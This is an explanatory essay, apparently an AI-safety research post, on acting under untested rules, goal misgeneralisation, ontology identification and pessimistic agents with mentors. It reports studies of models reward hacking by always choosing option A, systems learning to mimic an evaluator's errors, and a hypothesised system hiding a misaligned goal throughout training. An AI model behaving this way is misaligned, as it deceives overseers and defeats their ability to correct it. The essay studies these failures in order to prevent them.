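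Retractions give some evidence of how often arguments are wrong. According to research that Ord and colleagues cite, journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Longer arguments have more places for errors. One safety analysis for an earlier collider used about 30 steps to derive a risk of less than two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

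P(X | not A) is much harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what it should be. The total in the example ranges from about one in a billion if P(X | not A) is close to zero to about one in a thousand if it is close to one. This is the same difficulty as in the previous section, because "not A" is a catch-all. The decomposition shows that one in a billion is far too confident unless there is reason to think disaster is unlikely even if the argument fails, but it doesn't provide a reliable figure to use instead.

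A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion. The earlier collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that its safety case relied partly on the Earth's survival. This was weaker evidence than it seemed, because nobody would be left to observe the Earth's destruction. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, even lower than before.

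Ord and colleagues recommend adding independent arguments. Suppose two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and the disaster has a 1% chance of happening only if both are wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong one time in a million, and the total risk falls to about one in 90 million. But it is easy to overestimate how independent the arguments are. Two neural networks trained on the same spaced cells have the same gap in their data. If they also have similar inductive biases, they may fill it with the same wrong rule, so their agreement would add very little confidence in that rule.

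### Error bars on physical constants

In 1986, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared the uncertainties physicists had reported for constants such as the speed of light with later measurements. According to *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999), they counted how often a new value was more than 2.3 standard deviations from the old one, using the old value's reported uncertainty. With accurate uncertainties and normally distributed errors, this should happen about 2% of the time, but it happened about 10% to 40% of the time.

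*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (2012) gives two examples of understated uncertainty. Robert Millikan's 1912 value for the charge of the electron was wrong by three standard deviations because he used a faulty figure for the viscosity of air. The second example is a measure of how strongly kaon decays violate charge-parity symmetry. Six measurements made before 1973 agreed reasonably well, but later, more accurate ones differ from their average by about seven standard deviations, and nobody has found a fault in the experiments that explains the difference.

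Later studies found the same pattern in larger datasets. *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (Shlyakhter, 1994) compared old and new values for 340 quantities in particle and nuclear physics. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) compared pairs of measurements of the same quantity, using 41,000 measurements from several fields.

| Study | Comparison | Size of difference, in standard deviations | Expected | Found |
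|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henrion and Fischhoff | New and old values of physical constants | Over 2.3 | 2% | 10–40% |
| Shlyakhter | New and old values in particle and nuclear physics | Over 2 | 5% | 15–30% |
| Bailey | Pairs of measurements of physical constants | Over 2 | 4.6% | 22% |
| Bailey | Pairs of measurements in particle physics | Over 2 | 4.6% | 16% |
| Bailey | Pairs of results in medicine | Over 2 | 4.6% | 18% |

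These studies measure slightly different things. Shlyakhter treated the new value as a substitute for the truth, and used only cases where it was at least four times as precise as the old one. He also excluded old values that were more than ten standard deviations off, so his figures leave out the worst mistakes. Bailey's method does not need a true value, but two measurements can agree and both be wrong. In physics, Bailey found that measurements made around the same time agreed better than those made years apart, perhaps because the experimenters shared methods or expectations.

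Forecasts did even worse. In the forecasts of population and energy use that Shlyakhter studied, almost half of the outcomes were more than two standard deviations from the predicted value, if we treat the forecasters' high and low figures as one standard deviation above and below it.

The record supports widening reported uncertainties. On the curve that Shlyakhter fitted to the physics data, a 95% range needs about 3.8 standard deviations instead of the usual 1.96. But the record doesn't measure how often an untested rule is wrong. In most of these cases, physicists measured the same quantity again with better instruments and found that the earlier value was too high or too low. If a learner predicts that two adjacent live cells will survive and they die, a wider range would not cover the error.

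Some of the errors did come from influences nobody had considered. Bailey describes how physicists at the LEP collider went five years without suspecting that electric current leaking from a nearby railway was disturbing their magnets and affecting their measurements. Better monitoring of the magnets could reveal the problem because the railway had been running all along, but it would not reveal a rule whose triggering conditions never occur.

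### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber O-rings should have sealed. The launch temperature was 31°F (about −1°C). The 23 earlier flights for which there were data had launched at between 53°F and 81°F (Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz, 2008, *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*).

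Cherry's *Challenger* reprints the introduction to a 1989 analysis of these flights by Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley. They describe a teleconference the night before the launch, in which engineers and managers discussed the cold. A graph showed the temperature and the number of damaged O-rings for each flight that had any damage, and it showed no clear trend. It omitted the flights without damage because the engineers thought those flights gave no information about the effect of temperature. The trend is easy to see when they are included. According to the list of flights in *Case study*, all four launches below 65°F damaged O-rings in these joints, but only three of the nineteen warmer launches did.

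Some engineers wanted to wait until the temperature was at least 53°F. They also had a physical reason to expect trouble, because cold O-rings are harder and take longer to seal the joint. But the rocket's manufacturer called the temperature data inconclusive and recommended launching.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used logistic regression, which makes the logarithm of the odds of damage a straight-line function of temperature. If p is the probability that a given O-ring suffers damage and T is the temperature in °F, fitting this model to the 23 flights gives

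ln(p / (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 T.

At 60°F, the formula predicts damage to an average of 0.8 of the six O-rings, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 1.6. At 31°F, it predicts damage to 4.9 of them, with an interval from about one to almost six. The data support a strong temperature effect but leave its size at 31°F very uncertain. Damage did not always lead to disaster, and Dalal and his co-authors estimated the probability of a catastrophic joint failure as at least 13% at 31°F, compared with at least 2% at 60°F.

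Even the wide interval assumes that the same straight line continues for 22 degrees below the coldest earlier launch. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, distinguishes a model's structural assumptions, such as the shape of a curve, from the numbers estimated within it. The interval allows for uncertainty about the numbers but not about the shape. If the rubber behaved completely differently below 40°F, none of the 23 flights would have shown it. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz consider regressions of this kind unsuitable for forecasts outside the observed temperatures. They propose a Bayesian model that explicitly includes engineers' judgement about the effect of cold.

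This case shows that data can contain a useful warning about untested conditions even if they can't give a precise probability. The warning depended on the assumption that whatever made cool launches worse than warm ones would also apply in colder weather, which the physical properties of rubber supported. The case is a single launch that people study because it ended in disaster, so we can't use it to estimate how often extrapolations fail.

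### Base rates for learned dynamics

The errors of physicists and engineers are only a rough guide to those of trained networks. Physicists search for mistakes by varying the conditions of an experiment, even in ways they don't expect to matter, whereas a network trained on a fixed set of recordings can learn only from the variation they contain. A network may also give a single prediction with no estimate of its uncertainty, which leaves no error bar to widen.

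People's calibration also varies with the task. Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that weather forecasters' probabilities of rain match how often it rains. They attribute this to practice with many similar forecasts and quick feedback. Financial analysts, by contrast, substantially overestimated the growth of company earnings. A learner gets constant feedback, but only on the rules that come into play, so good calibration on familiar cases is poor evidence of good calibration on an untested rule.

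Developers could get more relevant figures by removing known rules from the training data and testing whether the network fills the gaps. If they removed 30 rules, one at a time, and the network filled every gap correctly, the 95% upper bound on its error rate would still be about 10% by the rule of three, far above one in a thousand. That bound would apply to the rule that is really missing only if it is like the 30 they removed, and in the two-bit experiment even the two bits were not alike in this way.

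## Goals whose success or meaning depends on unobserved cases

An agent's goal can depend on unobserved cases in three ways. Its plan may work only if the agent is right about a rule that its observations never exercised. Its goal may have matched the intended one throughout training but differ from it in a new situation. Or the goal may involve a concept, such as "diamond" or "person", and nobody has decided how that concept applies in the new situation.

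These problems need different remedies. An experiment can settle what a rule does. If an agent may have learned the wrong goal, its designers know what they wanted and can look for a case where the intended and learned goals lead to different behaviour. But if nobody has a view about how the concept applies, neither experiments nor the designers' intentions can settle the question, so someone has to decide.

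### A ring of twelve cells

Suppose an agent has seen only spaced cells, so sixteen tables fit its observations. It has one chance to choose a starting pattern for a ring of twelve cells, and its goal is to keep as many cells as possible alive in the long run.

If the agent leaves two dead cells between live ones, four cells are certain to stay alive forever, because the agent has seen every three-cell pattern involved. It could instead make all twelve cells live, but each would then be in the middle of the pattern 111, which the agent has never seen. All twelve survive if 111 gives live, but if it gives dead, they all die at the next step and stay dead, because 000 gives dead.

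Let p be the agent's probability that 111 gives live. Filling the ring keeps 12p cells alive on average, so it beats spacing when

12p > 4, or p > 1/3.

An agent that considers the sixteen tables equally likely has p = 1/2 and expects six live cells from filling the ring. It therefore fills the ring, giving up four certain live cells and accepting an even chance of ending with none, although it has no evidence about 111.

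The agent has other options too. If live and dead cells alternate, the six live ones survive the first step because 010 gives live. The dead ones are in the middle of the pattern 101, which is also new. If 101 gives dead, six cells stay alive for ever. If 101 gives live, the ring fills up after one step and everything then depends on 111. With q as the probability that 101 gives live, and the two outcomes independent, the expected number of survivors is

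6(1 − q) + 12pq.

Filling the ring beats alternating only if p is above one half. With even odds for both patterns, both plans average six, although filling kills everything half the time and alternating does so only a quarter of the time. An agent that compares only averages has no reason to prefer alternating, the safer plan.

The threshold of one third is the safe plan's yield divided by the risky plan's best result. If filling the ring could keep 1,200 cells alive instead of twelve, it would beat spacing whenever p was above 1/300. The higher a plan's best result, the less confidence in the untested rule is needed for the gamble to look worthwhile.

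### Why planners find optimistic errors

Many systems have a single learned model instead of sixteen weighted tables. Suppose a network has learned Rule 204, under which every cell keeps its state, but the world follows Rule 4, under which a live cell survives only if both its neighbours are dead. For a random ring, the network predicts an average of six surviving cells. The true average is 1.5, because each cell has a one in eight chance of being live with two dead neighbours, so the network overestimates the average by 4.5 cells.

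A planner compares all 4,096 possible rings and picks the full one, which has the highest predicted value. The network predicts twelve survivors for that ring, but there are none, a larger error than for any other ring.

A pessimistic error does less damage. Suppose the agent has learned Rule 4 but the world follows Rule 204. The agent alternates live and dead cells, and six survive, as it predicted. Filling the ring would have kept twelve alive, but the agent never finds this out.

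Searching more plans can also lead to a worse choice, even when the model's errors average zero. Suppose a tested plan is worth 4 and every untested plan is worth 1. The model has a one in ten chance of overestimating each untested plan by 5, and otherwise underestimates it by 5/9, so its average error is zero. But any plan it overestimates appears to be worth 6, so the planner chooses such a plan over the tested one and gets 1 instead of 4. If the errors are independent, this happens 41% of the time with five untested plans, 88% of the time with twenty, and almost always with a hundred.

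A planner with accurate probabilities would avoid this problem because it would discount surprisingly good predictions by the right amount. If 111 produces a live cell in half of all worlds like this one, then filling the ring keeps six cells alive on average. But observing spaced cells can't show whether that fraction is correct.

### Goals that matched throughout training

An agent can also predict its surroundings well and still do the wrong thing because it has learned a different goal from the intended one. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using the video game CoinRun. The agent starts on the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it somewhere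 else, the agent skilfully reached the end of the level but missed the coin. The more often they had placed the coin at random during training, the less often this happened.

An agent can reach a goal without pursuing it, so success rates can be misleading. According to *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always on the right reached the coin in 59.1% of levels where it could be elsewhere, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The first agent was not looking for the coin and would continue past it. Another agent, which kept learning in the new levels without any information about rewards there, did go back for the coin.

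In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues collected examples from other settings and proposed a definition. A goal misgeneralises if the system still has the abilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour in the new situation fits some other goal. The system need not represent any goal internally. An agent that gets stuck because someone has turned its view upside down does not count, since it no longer does anything competently.

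In one of their examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. During training it had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too, although it could observe that it was losing reward, and it did worse than if it had done nothing.

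The problem can arise even without training on the task. The researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Every expression had two unknowns, and the computer in the dialogue asked for their values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when the expression was 6 + 2, it output "What's 6?" before giving the answer. The instructions were to give the value once all the variables were known, but the ten examples also fitted the rule "always ask something first". The examples would be just as ambiguous for later models, which are far more capable than Gopher.

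A trained agent provides a counterpart to the filled ring. It earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. It learned continuously in a world that was never reset. At first it chopped so badly that there were usually about ten trees, and any improvement brought more reward. Once it became competent, it cut down nearly all the trees and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned restraint. In a version where regrowth could stop completely, the trees died out for good.

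Shah and colleagues describe this agent as having learned the goal of chopping as fast as possible, although the intended goal was to chop sustainably. But the agent also had little experience of what happens when trees are scarce. Its behaviour could be explained equally well by the right goal and a wrong model of the dynamics.

The distinction matters for a system that plans with an explicit model of the world. A more accurate model would help an agent that wanted to preserve the trees. But *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if the agent's estimate of reward is biased, a more accurate model can lead to worse outcomes, because the agent pursues the wrong goal more competently.

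The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still lists goal misgeneralisation as one way AI systems can come to conflict with their developers' intentions. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) produced goal misgeneralisation in language models using training data that contained no wrong answers. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, they trained ten open models on multiple-choice maths questions where the correct answer was always option A, then tested the models on new questions with the answers shuffled.

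Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got 26% of the answers right, about the same as guessing. It scored 67% when the researchers also shuffled the answers during training. On about 29% of the questions, its written working reached the correct number but it selected the wrong option, so it had not simply forgotten how to do maths. Some larger Qwen2.5 models stayed accurate and rarely defaulted to A. Training rewarded "choose the right answer" and "choose A" equally, so the difference must come from the models' inductive biases, including whatever they had learned before this training.

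Further training with shuffled answers supplies the missing distinguishing cases, but it did not always remove the tendency to choose A. After this training, two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A about 84% of the time on a small set of questions about other subjects.

### Answers that the evaluator would accept

Developers may want an AI to tell them things that they cannot check themselves. The problem of *eliciting latent knowledge* is how to train an AI to report honestly what it believes about such things. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the example of a system trained on a human engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if every label is right, the system might learn either to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. The two give different answers only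 when the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

Let Y be the truth, E the evaluator's judgement and D the system's answer. An honest system gives the value of Y that it considers most probable. An *evaluation simulator* gives D = E. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

1. The reward in training depends on the evaluator's best guess, and the evaluator makes no mistakes there.
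2. The evaluator does make mistakes in some situation outside training.
3. The training procedure is indifferent between systems that perform optimally in training, so that for all the developers know, it may produce any of them.

Training may therefore produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. The proof uses a system that pursues D = E perfectly in every situation. Since E is always right in training, this system earns as much reward there as an honest one, so an indifferent training procedure may produce it. In the situation where the evaluator is mistaken, the system repeats the mistake, even if it has worked out the truth.

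A companion theorem covers evaluators that make mistakes during training. If systems can learn to predict those mistakes, every system that performs optimally in training is an evaluation simulator, because honest answers would sometimes receive less reward.

The indifference assumption is the most open to doubt. Abbe and colleagues' networks usually had a strong preference about how to fill a gap, and Mishra and colleagues' models did not all learn to choose A. A training procedure might likewise have an inductive bias that always leads to honest systems, and the theorem would not rule this out. Yet the paper's abstract states that no training strategy based only on behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. That claim depends on indifference. Without that assumption, perfect feedback alone still gives developers no guarantee of honesty, so they need some other reason to expect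 it. The theorem also does not give the probability that training will go wrong.

It is much harder to deny that the evaluator will make mistakes somewhere. Developers could plant subtle bugs themselves, so they would know the right label even when the engineer would be fooled. A system that imitated the engineer would then lose reward. But the planting process would in effect become part of the evaluator, and the same ambiguity would return for any kind of bug the developers didn't know how to plant.

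Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the system share the same variables, so that it is always clear what a question refers to. The problem would be harder without this assumption, because the system's model of the world might contain nothing that corresponds to the question, and it is unclear what an honest answer would be in that case.

Training may also fail to exclude a system that hides its goal. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, describe a system that has some other goal but understands that its designers would penalise it for showing this. It would behave well throughout training, so its behaviour there could not distinguish it from a system that wants what its designers want.

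### Predicting an agent from its past choices

Suppose we know an agent's goal and have watched it make good decisions in one environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how far we can then predict what it will do in a new one. They assume that the agent's beliefs match everything observed in the first environment, and that it chooses whatever it expects to work best.

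In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. So far, 40% of patients have had good blood pressure. Now all patients will also take a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. The AI knows how well the treatments work for the original 40%, but it has never seen the other 60% with good blood pressure. The table shows two sets of beliefs that fit all the observations.

| Patients | Treatment A works for | Treatment B works for |
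|---|---|---|
| The 40% with good blood pressure, as observed | All | Half |
| The other 60%, as observed without the second drug | A third | A third |
| The other 60% with the second drug, first set of beliefs | Two thirds | None |
| The other 60% with the second drug, second set of beliefs | None | All |
| Everyone with the second drug, first set of beliefs | 80% | 20% |
| Everyone with the second drug, second set of beliefs | 40% | 80% |

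An AI with the first set of beliefs will choose A, and one with the second set will choose B. Until the second drug arrives, nothing in the data or the AI's behaviour shows which set it has.

A simple condition determines when we can be sure. Let q be the share of patients who already had good blood pressure, and let a and b be the success rates of the two treatments among them. The AI is certain to prefer A if

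q(a − b) > 1 − q.

The left side is A's known advantage, and the right side is the largest disadvantage it could have among the unobserved patients. Here the known advantage is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and the possible disadvantage is 0.6, so A could be worse overall. With the same success rates, q would have to be above two thirds for A to be certainly better. Evidence from several environments can narrow the possibilities further. But if the AI learns only that something about the patients has changed, and not how, no amount of past behaviour rules out any decision.

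The limits are wider if the AI may be pursuing a proxy. Suppose a treatment that really works has at least a 90% chance of also succeeding by the AI's own standard. The lower limit on A's advantage, in the AI's view, then drops from −0.4 to −0.64. If we know nothing about how the two standards are related, the limit drops to −1, and we can't infer anything about the AI's next choice from its behaviour.

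These worst-case limits apply to someone who can observe only the agent's behaviour. Knowing how similar agents behaved can help. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross in small mazes, some with a second goal after the first. Training on a red cross doesn't settle whether the agent should value redness, crosses or only the combination. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, many of them unfamiliar, and recorded which one it reached first.

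The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young scored every object for each agent using its choices on some of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage of training often lasted through the second, and when the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new one. A model with only a few parameters could predict much of this from an agent's training history, even for types of training it had not been fitted to.

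This is encouraging, but the mazes were simple and the experimenters knew exactly which features a goal could involve. The features that matter most also differ between systems. Kang and colleagues' video models relied most on colour and least on shape, while Brown and Young found more reliance on shape than on colour.

### When a concept comes apart

The designers of CoinRun wanted the agent to get the coin, but in other cases the designers may not have wanted anything in particular. Suppose the agent with the ring discovers that each cell has two halves, which had always been in the same state, and finds a way to make one half of every cell live and the other dead. The ring then has twelve live cells if a cell counts as live when either half is live, and none if both halves must be live. All earlier observations fit both definitions, and so does everything the designer said about live cells.

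AI safety researchers use the term *model splintering* for what happens when a concept that is clear in one model of the world divides into several in a more detailed model, so that a goal using the concept no longer has a definite meaning. This can happen because the agent enters an unfamiliar situation, or because it learns a more accurate model of the dynamics in a familiar one.

The closely related *ontology identification* problem is how to connect a goal to the right things in a learner's model when the model's basic categories may change. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* uses the goal of making as much diamond as possible because it looks precise. A diamond consists of carbon atoms, each bonded to four others. If a program represents carbon atoms as type-6 objects, it can count those bonded to exactly four others of the same type.

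Now suppose the program treats atoms as indivisible and considers only universes built from them. Experiments then reveal atomic nuclei. The simplest explanation left to the program is that it lives in a universe of indivisible atoms, where an enormous computer simulates nuclear physics and sends the results to the program's camera. It would try to make diamonds in the supposed universe outside the simulation, and what it would do in ours is hard to predict. For such a program, assigning zero probability to a universe without indivisible atoms has the same effect as not caring what happens there.

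A more flexible program could adopt nuclear physics, but it would still need a definition of "carbon" in the new model. The seemingly obvious definition, an atom with six protons, includes carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as the most common kind of carbon but is heavier because it has two more neutrons. The program may have a complete model of carbon-14 and still have no way to determine whether a diamond made from it counts.

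Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of how much we should care about it. People formed their concept of a person from whole human beings. Once we describe minds in terms of their parts, chimpanzees turn out to have some of those parts and lack others, such as recursive language. Any new definition in terms of parts implies an answer about chimpanzees, whether or not its author intended one. An AI could ask its programmers what to do, but it would then need a definition of "programmer" that also still worked after its model of the world changed.

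Giving the learner correct dynamics does not solve the problem. *The optimizer won’t just guess your intended semantics* imagines a programmer who fixes the dynamics in advance, using an accurate simulation of quantum chemistry, and searches only for a starting state and a way to read predictions from the simulation. The programmer hopes to find diamonds by looking for carbon atoms in the simulation. But the search may find a starting state in which the simulated atoms form a computer that runs a more efficient model of the world. The predictions would be good, but the simulated carbon atoms would be parts of the computer and would not represent real carbon.

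### Whether the right concepts come naturally

One reader of that essay is more hopeful, and argues in a comment that we should look for what many good models have in common instead of searching inside a single one. If "strawberry" is a useful concept, most models that predict the world well should contain it in some form, and it should still be there after the learner discovers new physics. An AI might also learn such widely shared concepts by default.

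*Finding gliders in the game of life*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explores a way to locate such a concept. The Game of Life is a two-dimensional relative of the row of cells, and small patterns called gliders can travel across its grid. In the paper's example, scientists see only the readings of two sensors. The second fires exactly 100 steps after the first on 0.01% of steps, compared with the 0.0001% expected by chance. The scientists train a model to predict the sensors, then look for whatever inside it explains the coincidence. The explanation turns out to be gliders, even though the scientists had no definition of one.

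The method has trouble with gliders that arise in unusual ways. In the training data, gliders arise by chance from the random starting grid, and the explanation comes to include that origin. If a machine that produces gliders appears, the method flags its gliders as anomalies, although most people would still call them gliders. ARC suggests identifying a glider as the most recent common cause of the two signals, which would leave out how it arose, but is unsure whether this will work.

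Others argue that training fixes an agent's values less firmly than its abilities. If an agent wrongly believes that its world follows Rule 204 and fills the ring, every cell dies, and it learns from the failure that something is wrong. If it has settled on counting half-live cells as live, everything goes as it predicted. Errors in a model of the world tend to spoil many kinds of predictions and plans, so training removes them, and a capable agent has its own reasons to correct any that remain. But training may not penalize an error in the agent's values, and afterwards the agent judges any proposed correction by the values it already has. It might want to have the values its designers intended, but only if training had already given it that wish.

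Mishra and colleagues' results partly support each side. The models that worked out the right number and still chose A had kept much of their ability while losing the goal. The larger models that resisted show that this loss isn't inevitable, even when the reward does nothing to prevent it. However, a concept can be natural without being the intended one. For example, "the end of the level" and "the first option" are simple, useful concepts that many models would share.

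Redundancy also helps more with ordinary cases than with borderline ones. If most good models of the world contain something like "diamond", an agent could probably find the diamonds in a jewellery shop. But those models might all distinguish carbon-12 from carbon-14, or represent a chimpanzee's brain in the same detail, and that still wouldn't determine whether a carbon-14 diamond should count or how much a chimpanzee matters.

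## Ways to act before a rule has been tested

An agent may have to act before anyone has tested a rule or decided what the agent's goal means in a new case. Doing nothing isn't always safe, because some machines run out of control when nobody steers them. The agent can plan for the worst plausible rule, or test the rule where a bad result would do little damage. Its developers can also train it on cases where the intended goal and other possible goals call for different actions, or have a second system weigh several theories and block actions that look dangerous.

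| Response | What it requires | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for the worst | A list of candidates that includes the truth, and usually a trusted adviser | Good gambles forgone, and a great deal of computing |
| Try the rule on a small scale | A barrier that holds whatever the result | Whatever the test destroys |
| Train on distinguishing cases | Access to such cases, and the right reward in them | Extra training, and a search for the cases |
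| Keep several theories in play | Enough probability on the true theory | Harmless actions blocked |

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent with a mentor, which is a person or a trusted program that can choose actions on its behalf. At each step the agent does three things:

1. It ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a chosen share, β.
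2. For every possible policy, it finds the lowest expected reward in any of the models it has kept. It selects the policy for which this worst case is best.
3. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its posterior, and works out how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result beats its own worst case by more than a random margin, or if its own worst case is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

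In the ring of twelve cells, an agent gives each of the sixteen candidate rules a probability of 1/16. Any fifteen of them total only 0.9375, so with β = 0.95 the agent has to keep all sixteen. Filling the ring could leave nothing alive, while spacing the cells keeps four alive under every candidate. No other pattern has a better worst case, because at most four cells can survive in the long run under Rule 36, one of the sixteen. The agent therefore spaces the cells, no matter how many more another pattern might have kept alive.

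This caution depends on the posterior. If the agent were 96% sure of Rule 204, then with β = 0.95 it would keep only that rule's table and fill the ring.

Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Take any such event E, and imagine a world model that matches the real world until E happens and then gives no reward ever again. If w is the prior probability of that model, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

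1 − (1 − β)/w.

With w at one in a million, β has to be 0.99999999 for this guarantee to reach 99%.

Until E happens, the real world and the imagined one fit the observations equally well, so their relative odds don't change. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the imagined model and expects no reward from causing E. Leike and Hutter used the same threat of permanent punishment in their dogmatic prior to trap an agent in a foolish policy. Here the threat stops the agent from causing anything that hasn't happened before, unless the mentor does something new.

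The theorem assumes that the real world is among the agent's models and that those models can detect E, although no person needs to be able to define E. It also assumes unlimited computing power, since the calculation is feasible only for very simple sets of models. The theorem does not restrain the mentor, who may fill the ring if they wrongly believe in Rule 204.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, obtain similar results with a simpler design. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a reward of −L. Once the agent is used to high rewards, it expects that trying something new could gain it little and lose it a lot. Suppose L = 99, and the agent can count on 0.9, while a new plan would yield either 1 or −99. The agent rejects the plan if it thinks the chance of −99 is above one in a thousand. Whenever its expected reward drops too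 low, a mentor takes over.

Every moment is new in some respect, so Ebtekar and Cohen count a moment as more novel when a shorter program can read through the history and stop at exactly that moment. They prove that the agent's own planning never causes an event that a sufficiently simple program can detect, unless a mentor has caused it first. They also give a rate at which the agent catches up with the best of several mentors, which the 2020 results did not include.

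The mentors have to remain available for a long time, though. They also take over at random times, and on the schedule used in the proof, these turns become rarer but longer. If the agent discounts future rewards by 1% per step, I calculate that the random turns alone put a mentor in control about 70% of the time after a million steps and about 4% after a trillion.

Engineers have had practical versions of pessimism since 2020 in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from fixed recordings and can't try anything itself. One method, MOPO, lowers each predicted reward by a penalty that grows with the model's estimated error. Another, MOReL, trains several networks and treats a situation as unknown if their predictions differ too much. In the model it uses for planning, unknown situations lead to a dead end with a low reward. MOReL will count a full ring as unknown if one network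 has learned Rule 4 and another Rule 204. But if all of them have learned Rule 204, their predictions match and the planner fills the ring.

In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues still give MOPO as the representative defence against errors in learned dynamics. Other common methods use no model of the world and keep the agent's actions close to those in its recordings. Developers of language models do something similar when they penalise a model for drifting from an earlier version that imitates people.

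An imitator may not know what a person would do in an unfamiliar situation. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) discusses an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible model of the person, and asks for help with the remaining probability. Suppose one model gives two actions probabilities of 60% and 40%, and another gives them 10% and 90%. The imitator takes the first action 10% of the time and the second 40%, and asks for help the other 50%. The paper describes this as avoiding anything the person might never do, rather than only what they would never do.

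### Trying the rule on a small scale

A pessimistic agent may never test a useful rule. If it can experiment, it may do better by testing the rule where little can go wrong.

Suppose the agent with the ring puts three live cells side by side, leaves at least two dead cells on each side of them, and fits two more isolated live cells into the rest of the ring. At the next step, the agent sees what 011, 111 and 110 produce. The dead cells beside the block have the patterns 001 and 100, which the agent has already seen produce dead cells, so nothing can spread. At worst the whole block dies, and two cells survive instead of four. In a ring of 12,000 cells, where spacing keeps 4,000 alive, a test block would put only two at risk, while filling the ring would risk all 4,000.

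The test result is useful only if the agent can act on it later. Suppose the agent will set up N more rings of twelve and assigns probability p to 111 giving live. Compared with spacing every ring, the test gains an average of 8pN cells and loses at most two. It is therefore worthwhile if p is above 1/(4N), which is 1/4 for one more ring and 1/400 for a hundred.

But the barrier can depend on an untested rule too. Suppose each outcome depends on five cells instead of three. The neighborhood of the dead cell beside the block then includes two live cells in a row on one side, a pattern that never occurred in the spaced rows, so the cell might come alive and the block might spread around the ring. To argue for containment, the agent relied on the entries for 001 and 100, but it also assumed that cells further away don't matter. The planners of the Castle Bravo test made a similar mistake when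 they based their safety zone on a predicted yield that left out the lithium-7 reaction.

To allow for this, let r be the probability that the barrier fails, and D the number of cells lost if it does. The test is then worthwhile on average only if, roughly,

8pN > 2 + rD.

With p = 1/2, a hundred more rings and a million cells at stake outside the barrier, r has to be below about 0.0004 for the test to be worth running. A record of spaced cells can't show whether r is that low. If the loss would be permanent and very large, rD can outweigh the value of anything the test might reveal, and it makes sense to look for a smaller test or a different barrier first.

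Testing everything is not a safe way to learn the untested rules. Ebtekar and Cohen note that an agent guaranteed to eventually find the best policy in any environment has to try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy the agent. Testing in a simulator avoids this danger, but the results depend on what the simulator's builders assumed about the rule.

### Training on cases that tell goals apart

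Training can correct an agent that has learned the wrong goal only if it includes cases where the right and wrong goals call for different behavior. If these cases are rare, they may have little effect on ordinary training. Suppose a mouse should reach the cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 999 of 1,000 mazes. A mouse that always goes to that corner gets almost the highest possible average reward.

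*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proposes training on *regret* instead, the difference between the best possible reward in a maze and the reward the agent gets. An adversary picks the mazes where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to reduce it. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can keep choosing mazes where the cheese is somewhere else, so nobody has to guess in advance that the mouse will prefer corners.

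They prove that if training only gets within ε of the best average reward, and no more than a share ε of the mazes are distinguishing cases, it may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere. They also prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible will be within ε of the best reward on any other mix of the same mazes, even if nearly all the mazes it meets later are distinguishing cases.

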